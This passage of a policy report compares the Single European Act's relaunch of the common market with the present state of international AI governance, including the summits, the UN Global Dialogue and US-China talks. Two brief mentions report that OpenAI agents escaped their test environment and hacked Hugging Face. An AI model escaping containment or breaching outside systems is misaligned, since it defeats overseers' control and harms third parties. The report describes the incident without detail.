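# The Single European Act as a precedent for restarting international AI governance

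## Europe's stagnation and the Single European Act

The twelve member states of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, signed the Single European Act in February 1986, and it took effect on 1 July 1987. The treaty was the first major revision of the Treaty of Rome, the Community's founding agreement of 1957. Its best-known clause set a deadline of 31 December 1992 for completing an internal market, an area in which goods, people, services and capital move without internal frontiers. Histories of European integration often credit the Act with ending a standstill that had lasted since the mid-1960s, during which governments blocked one another.

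### The promise of 1957

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Rome, agreeing to build a "common market" in which goods, services, people and capital could move freely. For goods, the treaty set out detailed steps that would take effect more or less automatically. The six states would cut the customs duties between them in stages and charge a common tariff on imports from outside. They finished this customs union in 1968, ahead of schedule. But for services, people and capital, governments kept most of their national barriers and left the details to later laws.

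Customs duties were easier to remove than barriers created by national technical rules. A product can cross a border duty-free and still go unsold because it does not meet the other country's rules. In the early 1980s, British officials noted that the French had applied several hundred times to have their standards accepted as equivalent to German ones and had never succeeded. Removing these barriers meant changing national laws subject by subject, which was the job of the Community's institutions.

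The Commission, the executive body in Brussels, proposes nearly all Community laws. The Council, made up of one minister from each government, adopts them. Ministers can change a Commission proposal only if they agree unanimously, which gives the Commission more influence than it would have if it only drafted laws.

The European Parliament had a much weaker role before the Act. It gave opinions on draft laws, which the Council could ignore. The Court of Justice settled disputes and answered questions from national judges about what Community law meant. It also established, case by case, that Community law took precedence over national law. The Treaty of Rome contained no such rule, but national courts accepted it. The European Council, the regular summit of heads of state or government, stood above these institutions and made the major political bargains, but it had no basis in the treaties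 until the Act.

### The empty chair and the oil shock

The first serious breakdown came in 1965. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, wanted a Europe of states and resented the Commission's ambitions, and the treaty was about to move more Council decisions to majority voting. France stopped sending its ministers to Council meetings, so historians call this the empty chair crisis.

France's boycott ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise, an understanding that a government could block a majority vote by claiming a very important national interest. This changed practice a good deal without changing the wording of the treaty. *The Myth of Eurosclerosis* (Awesti, 2009) summarises the usual account, in which individual states began blocking measures and the Commission had to assemble complicated package deals to get laws through. De Gaulle objected to supranational power more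 than to the market. He carried out the tariff cuts on time, and even during the boycott France supported the Commission in world trade talks.

The veto had a second, simpler source in Article 100 of the Treaty of Rome, the main legal basis for aligning national laws, which required unanimity in any case. In 1968 the Commission drew up a general programme for removing the barriers that remained after customs duties ended. Governments adopted it the next year but made almost no progress, since any one of them could block any law under it.

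Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Community in 1973, just as the economy began to slow. After the Arab-Israeli war that October, the oil exporters quadrupled their price, and Arab producers placed an embargo on the Netherlands. France and Britain declined to support the Dutch and made their own supply deals. Economic growth averaged more than 5% a year between 1960 and 1973, then fell to just above 2%, according to the National Bank of Belgium paper *Eurosclerosis 2.0 in a Changing World* (Wunsch and Langenus, 2026).

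Governments facing rising unemployment protected their own producers. Tariffs against their neighbours were no longer available, so they used subsidies, technical rules and other obstacles to imports. The British rescue of the carmaker British Leyland alone cost £1,500 million. Britain had also asked to renegotiate its membership terms almost as soon as it joined, and leaders spent summits that might have dealt with strategy arguing over who paid what.

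### From Fontainebleau to the signature

Several proposals for reform failed to produce a new treaty. The Belgian prime minister Leo Tindemans wrote one in 1975, a committee of "three wise men" wrote another in 1978, and the German and Italian foreign ministers offered a draft in 1981. Meanwhile, relations between France and West Germany, whose cooperation had driven most earlier advances, deteriorated over economic policy. In 1981, François Mitterrand's new Socialist government increased spending to stimulate growth, while West Germany prioritized price stability. Relations recovered after Helmut Kohl became German chancellor in October 1982.

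The deadlock broke at Fontainebleau, near Paris, on 25 and 26 June 1984, when the Community's ten leaders, now including Greece's, met during an open crisis over farm spending. According to CVCE's *Preparations for the Single European Act*, a history from a Luxembourg research centre, they agreed to raise the ceiling on the share of value added tax that went to the Community from 1% to 1.4%, trim farm spending and give Britain a correction to its budget contribution.

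They also appointed a committee on institutional reform, chaired by James Dooge, a former Irish foreign minister, and modelled on the group that had prepared the Treaty of Rome. Unusually, any national representative who disagreed with a proposal could have the objection recorded in the report, so the committee did not have to limit the text to what everyone accepted. It recommended a conference to negotiate a new treaty, despite the misgivings of its British, Danish and Greek members.

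In June 1985 the Commission, under its new president Jacques Delors, published a White Paper listing some 300 measures for completing the market by the end of 1992. The European Council endorsed it at Milan on 28 and 29 June. The Italian prime minister, Bettino Craxi, then called a vote on holding a treaty conference. The Council was used to deciding by consensus, and nobody had called a vote there before. Seven governments voted in favour. Britain, Denmark and Greece voted against, and their protests did not stop the conference.

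The conference opened on 9 September, and leaders reached a deal in Luxembourg on 2 and 3 December. Spain and Portugal joined on 1 January 1986. Ministers signed the Act in Luxembourg on 17 February and in The Hague on 28 February.

The Single European Act could enter into force only after all twelve signatories had ratified it. A majority had been enough to start the negotiation, but any single state could still have blocked the Act. The three governments outvoted in Milan all signed and ratified it.

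### What the Act changed

CVCE explains that the Act is called "single" because governments put both amendments to the Community treaties and an agreement on foreign policy cooperation into one document. The word does not refer to the single market.

| Subject | Change under the Act |
|---|---|
| Internal market | A target date of 31 December 1992, with Commission progress reports due before the end of 1988 and of 1990 |
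| Voting in the Council | Qualified majority voting for most internal market laws; unanimity stays for taxes, the free movement of persons and employees' rights |
| National exceptions | A state may apply its own rules after a majority vote, on grounds such as health or the environment, if the Commission confirms that they are not disguised trade barriers |
| Parliament | A second reading of many laws, and a veto over new members and association agreements |
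| Court | The Council may attach a lower court to hear certain cases from individuals and companies |
| Commission | The Council is to give it powers to carry out Community rules |
| New fields in the treaty | Monetary cooperation, health and safety at work, support for poorer regions, research, the environment |
| Foreign policy | A duty to consult and to seek common positions, with a small secretariat in Brussels |

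Qualified majority voting is a rule under which a law passes with a set share of weighted national votes, so that no single state can block it. The Act applied it to the subjects on which the old programme had stalled, but not to those where governments were most sensitive. Under Article 130s, the Council still had to act unanimously on the environment, even when choosing which environmental matters it would later decide by majority. Pappalardo's *The Single European Act* nevertheless counts the environment among the fields in which a qualified majority could now decide.

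Parliament's second reading was called the cooperation procedure. The Council first adopted a "common position" by qualified majority. Parliament then had three months to approve it, propose amendments or reject it, and doing nothing counted as approval. If an absolute majority of its members voted to reject, the Council could go ahead only by unanimity. If Parliament proposed amendments, the Commission had a month to decide which to take up. The Council could pass the revised text by qualified majority but could change it only unanimously. If it did nothing for three months, the proposal lapsed. The Council could therefore accept an amendment backed by the Commission more easily than it could remove one. This gave Parliament some influence over laws, though it still could not block a law that all the governments supported.

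The foreign policy provisions of the *Single European Act*, unlike its market rules, could not be enforced in court. The twelve member states agreed to "endeavour jointly to formulate and implement a European foreign policy" and, as far as possible, to refrain from impeding a consensus, but Article 31 excluded these commitments from the Court's jurisdiction. Anyone who uses the Act as a model for a single framework therefore needs to specify which set of provisions they mean.

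The Act is sometimes credited with things it did not contain. Wunsch and Langenus include "strict limits on State aid" (public subsidies to companies) among the things it created. The rules on state aid date from 1957, and the Act did not change them. Enforcement changed in the 1980s, as successive competition commissioners pursued subsidies that their predecessors had let pass. The distinction matters for any attempt to copy the reform, because passing new laws requires different things from enforcing existing ones more vigorously.

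### Two meanings of Eurosclerosis

The stagnation that the Act supposedly ended is usually called Eurosclerosis, after the medical term for a hardening of tissue. The word has two meanings, and the case for the Act depends on which is meant.

The older sense of "Eurosclerosis" is economic. Wunsch and Langenus credit the word to the German economist Herbert Giersch, and the text they have in mind is *Eurosclerosis* (Giersch, 1985), an eighteen-page discussion paper from the Kiel Institute for the World Economy. Although the word became associated with Giersch, the outgoing Commission president had already used it in the title of a New York speech on 7 December 1984, *Euro-sclerosis or Euro-rehabilitation?* (Thorn, 1984).

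Four years later, Giersch (1989), in *Europe's Prospects for the 1990s*, described Eurosclerosis as the label for "Europe's economic inflexibility in the trap of slow growth and high unemployment". In his account, labour costs rose faster than output per hour in the 1970s, so firms bought labour-saving equipment instead of creating jobs. They also shed their least productive staff, which raised average productivity and hid how far the underlying trend had slowed. Governments and organised interests then protected the remaining jobs and industries at the expense of outsiders, above all foreigners and the long-term unemployed.

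Very little of Giersch's diagnosis concerns treaties. The Act could help open product markets, and Giersch thought it had, writing that it "made the programme stick", meaning the White Paper's programme. But he made that remark in one entry of a list of twenty-two developments behind Europe's recovery, which also included cheaper oil, wage moderation, tax reform and lower inflation. The Act did much less about labour markets, which were at the centre of his diagnosis, and governments had expressly kept employees' rights out of majority voting. *Eurosclerosis at 40* (Schoefer, 2025) finds that European labour markets, unlike those for products and finance, are still largely unreformed, and suggests that their rigidity may still be holding back wages and productivity.

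In its second sense, "Eurosclerosis" refers to European integration and its supposed standstill between the empty chair crisis and the Act. People mixed the two senses early on. On 5 December 1985, two days after leaders had settled the terms of the Act, the chairman of the bank Credit Suisse gave a speech on the subject in Toronto. *Eurosclerosis* (Gut, 1985) listed the Community's unfulfilled promises among the charges against Europe, along with technological backwardness, rigid economic policies and unemployment. Gut judged the whole diagnosis "more like fiction than fact", pointing to Europe's 36% share of world trade and its current-account surplus. He was less optimistic about the Community, which he feared was turning into a pressure group for farmers at the taxpayer's expense.

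The second meaning makes the Act interesting as a precedent. Other negotiators might hope to imitate a treaty that restarts a stalled institution, but they have less use for one that coincides with falling oil prices.

### How much of the standstill was real

Awesti, a researcher at the University of Warwick, thinks the story of political stagnation is largely a myth. He argues that historians who look only at summits and treaties miss what happened below that level, and he has a good deal of evidence.

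Treaties of 1970 and 1975 gave Parliament the power to amend parts of the Community budget and to reject the whole of it. In 1979 voters elected its members directly for the first time. In 1980 the Court annulled a Council regulation because ministers had adopted it before hearing Parliament's opinion. Governments also launched the European Monetary System in 1979 to limit swings between their currencies, and it later served as a base for monetary union. They came to coordinate foreign policy regularly too, and took a common position at the 1975 Helsinki conference on security in Europe.

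His best evidence comes from the Court. National courts referred 9 cases to it in 1968 and 119 in 1978. In its 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* ruling, the Court set out the principle of mutual recognition, under which a state accepts a product approved under another state's rules without checking it again. The Court allowed exceptions for public health, consumer protection, fair trading and tax control, so the ruling could not create an open market by itself. But it was a large step towards one during the supposed paralysis, and it didn't need any government's vote.

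Awesti also cites figures for ordinary lawmaking. Between 1975 and 1984, the number of Commission proposals grew by a third, and the share that the Council adopted rose from 75% to 84%. These figures show that the Council could still reach agreement, but they are weaker evidence that the veto did no harm. An adoption rate counts a minor technical regulation the same as a law that opens a national market, and Awesti does not break the figures down by subject. The rate also excludes anything the Commission never proposed. Officials who expect a veto learn to propose what will pass, and that alone can raise the rate.

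Awesti concedes the other side's main point, writing of the "undoubted stalling of integration in the visible, 'high' political areas", and the record supports him. The Werner Report of 1970 set a timetable for full monetary union by 1980, but governments abandoned it. The reform plans of 1975, 1978 and 1981 produced no reform. The 1968 programme against non-tariff barriers, the closest precursor of the 1992 project, went unused for 15 years.

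The standstill was real but limited. The Community went on passing routine laws, and its Court grew stronger, but governments could not pass contested laws that exposed their own industries to competition, or agree on a new treaty. The Act was therefore a more modest achievement than its reputation suggests. Awesti notes that some of its supposed innovations, including environmental policy and foreign policy cooperation, also formalised what the Community was already doing. The reformers of 1985 could build on working institutions: an executive that drafted laws, a council that could adopt them and a court that national judges obeyed.

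Governments have been making promises about the international governance of artificial intelligence for some years. This report examines whether one legal framework could do for those promises what the Act did for the common market. The comparison is the report's own, and no scholar or official appears to have argued it in full. Whether it holds depends on which parts of the European reform made it succeed: the deadline, the list of laws, the majority votes, the interests of the firms and governments behind them, or the institutions that already existed. It also depends on whether those parts exist for AI or could be created.

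## Where international AI governance stands

Since 2023, governments have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence at a series of summits, in the G7 and the OECD, at the United Nations, and in direct talks between the United States and China. All of these have produced documents, and a few have created institutions, but none has produced a binding rule for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese.

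### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the most capable general-purpose models and the damage they might do through misuse or loss of control. Three more summits followed, and each host gave its summit a new name.

| Summit | Date | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU; an international scientific report on AI safety |
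| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Safety commitments by 16 companies; an agreement among ten countries and the EU to link the government institutes that test models |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | A voluntary declaration on spreading access to AI and its benefits |

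The company commitments made in Seoul are the most precise outcome of the AI summits so far. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, to define in advance the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level, and no outside body rules on whether a model has exceeded it.

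The change of names reflects a change of subject. AI100, a Stanford University project that assesses the state of AI every few years, criticised the shift from safety towards economic benefits in a report of 10 November 2026. It found that the consultations since Bletchley had brought no progress, and that their declarations had neither legal force nor normative effect, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that relays the Japanese daily Yomiuri. (The headline speaks of a five-year cycle of talks, but five years is the gap between AI100's reports. The summits had been running for three.)

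That verdict is right about the law, but "no normative effect" goes further than the evidence supports. Several developers have published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, and the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley has given officials in different countries a shared list of risks to debate.

### The G7, the OECD and two newer clubs

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. The G7 countries went further in 2023 with the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' reports on how they apply the code.

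This slow, technical work has continued. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing with notes from a meeting of AI policy specialists on 23 July, describes an updated version of the reporting scheme that draws on more sources of data. It also mentions efforts to get countries to adopt the OECD's classification of AI incidents. Without a common classification, two regulators cannot tell whether they are counting the same kind of event.

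China, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, has been building its own organisation, and so has the United States. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to deal with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Some specialists at the Brookings meeting called the Chinese body an exercise in optics, with no Western members and few African ones. Several asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no framework or roadmap.

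### The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue

Nearly every government takes part in AI governance through the United Nations. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly settled the details of both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss policy alongside companies, researchers and civil society.

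Governments approved the arrangement by consensus but wanted different things from it. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records both main positions. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, warned the others not to mistake the group's flexibility for compromise on "capacity-building". In UN usage, this means helping poorer countries acquire the computing power, data, skills and institutions to use and regulate AI. The European Union's speaker stressed the panel's scientific independence.

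The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, puts attendance at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts it at more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. At the session, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI and other initiatives.

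The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's office for digital technologies, gives the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
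- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Delegations would probably not object to any of these, which may be why they converged. None of them specifies a practice that governments should forbid or a test that a developer should run before releasing a model.

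The prepared statements show much less agreement below that level. EJIL: Talk! found explicit references to human rights law in the statements of the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in those of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan. The statements also contained little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. EJIL: Talk! thought only one theme, access to the technology, could produce commitments. Brookings reports a similar priority in the Dialogue's own consultations, where governments ranked capacity-building first, though nearly every other group ranked safety first.

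A second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs will have a harder job than López and Tammsaar, who co-chaired the first, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). López and Tammsaar only had to report what they heard, but the new co-chairs must work towards "common understandings" on priority areas.

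By the autumn, the UN's older bodies were also discussing AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) found that 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with only five speeches four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The scientific panel had just described how a group of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Even so, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

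### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could change the behaviour of most frontier developers without anyone else's agreement. They have been talking separately but have put little in writing. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. After Donald Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, written soon afterwards, noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

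When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a communication channel for AI incidents, which some have compared to the Cold War hotline. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese State Council promised it "in" November. The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said China had agreed to use it, but the Chinese announcement refers to AI throughout.

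The agreement omits details that a hotline would need to work. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent broke into a foreign hospital's computers, for example, the two governments could easily disagree about whether the incident qualified or was an ordinary cyberattack.

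Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific economies. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on military AI in a television interview. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from that interview. In one, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version is much broader. It would seem to cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, while the second would not.

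Bessent's remarks do not make clear which of the two Xi accepted, if either. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The 2024 nuclear statement was narrower, but both governments included it in their official accounts of that meeting. Earlier in 2026, the United States and China both declined to join a written declaration on responsible military AI that other countries drew up at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

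### What has stalled

People who call AI governance stalled could mean that governments meet too rarely, make too little binding law, agree on too little of substance, or fail to do what they agreed. These complaints call for different remedies, and some are better supported by evidence than others.

International AI governance has plenty of meetings. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, an official could have attended the G7 summit in Évian, Pax Silica in Washington, the Global Dialogue and two other UN gatherings in Geneva, China's World AI Conference in Shanghai, and a ministerial meeting of Pacific economies. If anything, there are too many. Small foreign ministries cannot staff them all, and a government that dislikes the direction of one forum can put its effort into another.

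No binding global agreement on AI exists. The summit declarations, the Hiroshima code, the OECD principles and the commitments that American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 are all voluntary. Years of talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty. The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention binds the states that ratify it, but neither is global.

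Specialists at the Brookings meeting thought the major scientific reports were converging on a similar set of dangers, including biological weapons, disruption to jobs and loss of individual autonomy. They also noted that risk categories from the international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law. Governments therefore increasingly agree on the dangers, but they have not agreed on what to do about them, or even on which problem comes first, as the Geneva consultations showed.

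Compliance is difficult to judge because so few commitments are specific enough to break. For example, a government can hardly violate the statement that nobody can govern AI alone. Even when a commitment is specific, as with the Seoul promises, outsiders can check that a company has published a framework but have little way to tell whether the company follows it. Participants at the Brookings meeting complained about this limited view into the laboratories. AI100 doubts that the two leading countries would keep to any rules, since both treat AI as a race they have to win. That forecast is reasonable, but there is not yet a record of broken international rules to support it.

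International AI governance has stalled in a narrow sense. Governments meet often and increasingly agree on the risks, but they have not turned that agreement into duties that a state or a frontier developer could be caught breaching. The European Community had a different problem in the early 1980s. Its institutions could make and enforce laws, but any government could block the contested ones. The published results of the AI forums give no sign that a veto is holding up a finished rule for frontier models, and nobody with the power to put such a rule to a vote has written one.

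### Whether there is anything to reopen

Talk of reopening or restarting AI governance implies an earlier agreement that governments could return to. The European Community had one in the Treaty of Rome, which allowed twelve years to establish the common market. By 1985 that deadline was more than fifteen years past, so governments were deciding how and when to carry out a commitment they had already ratified. Margaret Thatcher could oppose a new treaty, as she did at Milan, without opposing the common market.

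The old promise was also legally binding while politicians neglected it. The Court could decide *Cassis de Dijon* without waiting for ministers because it was interpreting the treaty's existing ban on import restrictions.

Governments have made no binding commitment to build a common system for AI. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI comes closest in breadth, but it creates no legal obligation, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. The United States and China both supported the Bletchley declaration, but it set no duties. Some older international law applies to AI, and UN General Assembly resolutions have stressed that international law covers its military uses. But that law restrains conduct in general and contains no such commitment, so no court could find that governments had failed to build a common system.

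States did keep one earlier promise. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* recounts that they agreed on the Dialogue in September 2024, settled its terms in August 2025 and launched it that September. They met in Geneva ten months later. A government gives up much less by promising to create a procedure than by promising to restrict its companies. Still, the Dialogue shows that the UN can carry out an agreed plan for AI on a reasonable timetable.

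A global framework for frontier AI would therefore be a new agreement rather than the revival of an old one. Governments would have to agree on its aim as well as its timetable, whereas the Single European Act did not have to settle an aim. They could, however, resume the discussion of catastrophic risk that they began at Bletchley and that received less attention at later summits.

### The case that it is too early to say

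Some observers, including Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), think a system of international AI governance is being built. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, they credit the UN with landmark documents since 2021, including the UNESCO recommendation, a human rights report that urged moratoriums on the most dangerous uses of AI, and a 2024 advisory report that led to the panel and the Dialogue. They see growing convergence around human rights in both. They write for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had proposed an international panel to the UN's advisers, so they are partly assessing their own idea. The Geneva statements are also evidence against the convergence they see on human rights.

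Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other channels for cooperation are shrinking. It has met once, and the scientific panel had published only a preliminary report by then. The first AI summit was three years ago. These efforts are young compared with the Treaty of Rome, which was nearly three decades old when governments revised it. Awesti's work on the 1970s is a warning that people easily mistake slow institutional growth for paralysis.

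By 1960, three years after signing their treaty, the six founding states had made their first tariff cuts under a schedule that bound all of them. International AI governance has been under way for the same length of time but has no such schedule. The technology also changes while diplomats prepare. Twenty-two months passed between the agreement to hold a Dialogue and its first session, and in the month of that session OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

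It is too early to call the UN's work stagnant. The word better describes efforts to agree on binding duties for frontier developers. Three years of summits have brought governments no closer to a text, and the American position has moved further from one. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as annual, but participants at the Brookings meeting noted that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, which makes the two-day New York session in May 2027 more important than its length suggests.

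## The common market recast as a list of laws with a deadline

The idea of completing the common market predated Jacques Delors. The German and Italian foreign ministers had called for it in their 1981 draft, leaders had repeated the call at Stuttgart in 1983, and Gaston Thorn, Delors's predecessor as Commission president, had sent governments about fifteen plans for it. Governments adopted none of Thorn's plans, and Delors later blamed the unanimity rule. In 1985 the new Commission turned the goal into a list of laws, set a final date for the whole list, and took up a way of writing product rules that left ministers with much less to argue about.

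### One theme out of four

In the autumn of 1984, before taking office, Delors toured the capitals with four ideas for relaunching the Community: a common defence, a monetary union, institutional reform and the internal market. According to Ballor's history of the White Paper, *Market Making as Crisis Management*, only the market won every government's support. Taylor (2007), writing in the Brussels newspaper European Voice, says more cautiously that it had the widest support. Delors himself would have preferred a single currency.

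The other three ideas would have required new commitments from governments. A common defence was awkward for neutral Ireland and for France, which kept its forces outside NATO's command. A monetary union would have taken control of interest rates away from national central banks. Institutional reform on its own meant arguing about power, and governments had already shelved two reports on it in the 1970s. The common market was the only one of the four that member states had already promised each other in a treaty, and governments with quite different economic policies could each expect to gain from it.

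Delors then reintroduced institutional reform as a way to complete the market. Taylor credits him with persuading Margaret Thatcher that the Community could not complete the market by 1992 without more majority voting. Thatcher disliked giving up vetoes, but she wanted the market, above all for British banks and insurers. Delors would probably have lost her support if he had started with the voting rule.

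Thatcher had also insisted that her nominee, Arthur Cockfield, a former trade minister, become commissioner for the internal market. Delors agreed and gave him an unusually wide brief covering financial services, company law, taxation and the customs union. Ballor thinks this sped up the drafting, because Cockfield did not have to negotiate with colleagues with overlapping responsibilities.

### Cockfield's list

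In mid-January 1985 Delors told the European Parliament that the Community should remove all its internal frontiers by 1992, a deadline that allowed two four-year Commission terms for the work. He said the builders of Europe knew what had to be done but were fumbling over "how to go about it". Cockfield had a plan ready by June. It resembled one that the chairman of Philips, the Dutch electronics company, had presented in 1984 with a deadline of 1990.

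The White Paper sorted the remaining barriers into three groups. The physical barriers were the checks at borders. The technical barriers were mostly differences between national product rules, but they also included public contracts that governments reserved for domestic firms and the separate licensing of banks in each country. The fiscal barriers were differences in value added tax and excise duties, which governments policed at the frontier. Cockfield argued that each group helped keep the others in place, because customs officers would stay at their posts as long as any reason for a check remained. A government that wanted to end frontier checks therefore had a reason to accept proposals it disliked.

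Ballor counts 279 measures and Taylor nearly 300. The total depends on when one counts, because the Commission withdrew and merged items over time. An annex set a date for the Commission to propose each measure and a date for the Council to decide on it.

The laws on the list were small, and it is much harder to oppose a law on toys as a loss of sovereignty than to oppose "European union" on those grounds. Officials could work on most of the laws separately, so a dispute over one did not hold up the others. The list also made delay easy to see, because anyone could compare the number of laws the Council had passed by a given month with the number it should have passed. Article 8B of the Act required the Commission to report on progress twice before the deadline.

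It is harder to say how much the list and the deadline achieved by themselves. According to Ballor, the Community passed only a handful of harmonising laws a year before 1985, and the pace picked up from 1988. But majority voting arrived in July 1987, which would explain the timing at least as well. Two earlier failures are more informative. The 1968 programme against technical barriers was also a list, and the Werner plan for monetary union also had a date. Governments let both lapse at a time when any one government could block any step. A list and a date were probably useful in 1985, but they cannot have been enough.

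The format also needs items specific enough to draft as laws, which the UN's Geneva dialogue on AI has yet to supply.

### What the date meant in law

Governments put the deadline in the treaty but not the list of laws. Under Article 8A, the Community "shall adopt measures" to establish the internal market progressively "over a period expiring on 31 December 1992". The White Paper, which contained the list, is mentioned only in a declaration attached to the *Single European Act*, in which governments expressed their "firm political will" to take the necessary decisions by then. The Commission could therefore revise the list without a new treaty.

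The second paragraph of the same declaration provides that the date "does not create an automatic legal effect". Governments were cautious because of what had happened after the Council missed the Treaty of Rome's own deadline for the common market, the end of 1969. In 1974 the Court ruled in favour of Jean Reyners, a Dutchman with a Belgian law degree whom the Belgian bar had refused because of his nationality. The Council had not passed the laws meant to open the professions, but the Court held that the deadline had expired and that Reyners could rely on the treaty directly. A similar ruling in 1993 could have struck down every barrier that ministers had not removed, including those they had deliberately kept.

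In December 1993 Florus Wijsenbeek, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, landed at Rotterdam on a flight from Strasbourg and refused to show his passport, arguing that internal frontiers had ceased to exist that January. The Court rejected his argument in 1999, holding that the passing of the deadline did not oblige a state to abolish passport checks when the Council had not adopted measures abolishing them.

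The date still had some legal weight. "Shall adopt" is an instruction to the institutions, and the European Parliament sued the Commission in 1993 for failing to propose laws on the free movement of people. The case lapsed after the Commission proposed them. As a fallback, Article 100B provided that the Commission and the member states would list during 1992 the national rules not yet harmonised. The Council could then declare by qualified majority that one state's rules were equivalent to another's, but it never used this power.

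Other clauses softened the target. Article 8C allowed temporary exceptions for weaker economies, and Greece attached a declaration that the programme must not harm sensitive sectors. Italy had wanted a far more ambitious treaty, and when it ratified the Act it complained that such exceptions "significantly reduce its scope".

The deadline of 31 December 1992 was mainly political, though it came with a reporting duty. A government that missed it faced embarrassment and complaints from firms that had planned for it, but no penalty.

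### A liqueur and its consequences

The Court had already shown how to shorten the list. In the 1970s the German retailer Rewe wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur containing between 15% and 20% alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%. The rule applied equally to German and French producers, but it kept the French drink out of German shops.

The German government defended the rule partly on health grounds, arguing that weak spirits could get people used to alcohol more easily than strong ones. It also said weaker drinks had an unfair advantage because alcohol was the most heavily taxed ingredient. The Court rejected these arguments because Germans could already buy plenty of weak drinks, many of them diluted strong ones, and a label showing the alcohol content would protect buyers well enough. It ruled that a drink lawfully made and sold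 in one member state should be free to enter the others unless the importing state had a sufficiently good reason to stop it.

In 1980 the Commission announced that it would apply this reasoning as a general policy. If governments usually had to accept products made under each other's rules, the Community did not need a law on the strength of liqueurs, or on most other products whose traditional recipes differed between countries. It could limit its laws to cases where governments had good reasons to refuse each other's products.

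The Court had accepted public health and consumer protection as grounds for refusing imports, so mutual recognition helped least with goods that could injure someone. An importer might overturn a German rule on liqueur but would find it harder to overturn one on boilers. Importers also had to go to court product by product, while local competitors sold goods that met the national rules.

### One toy under the old method and the new

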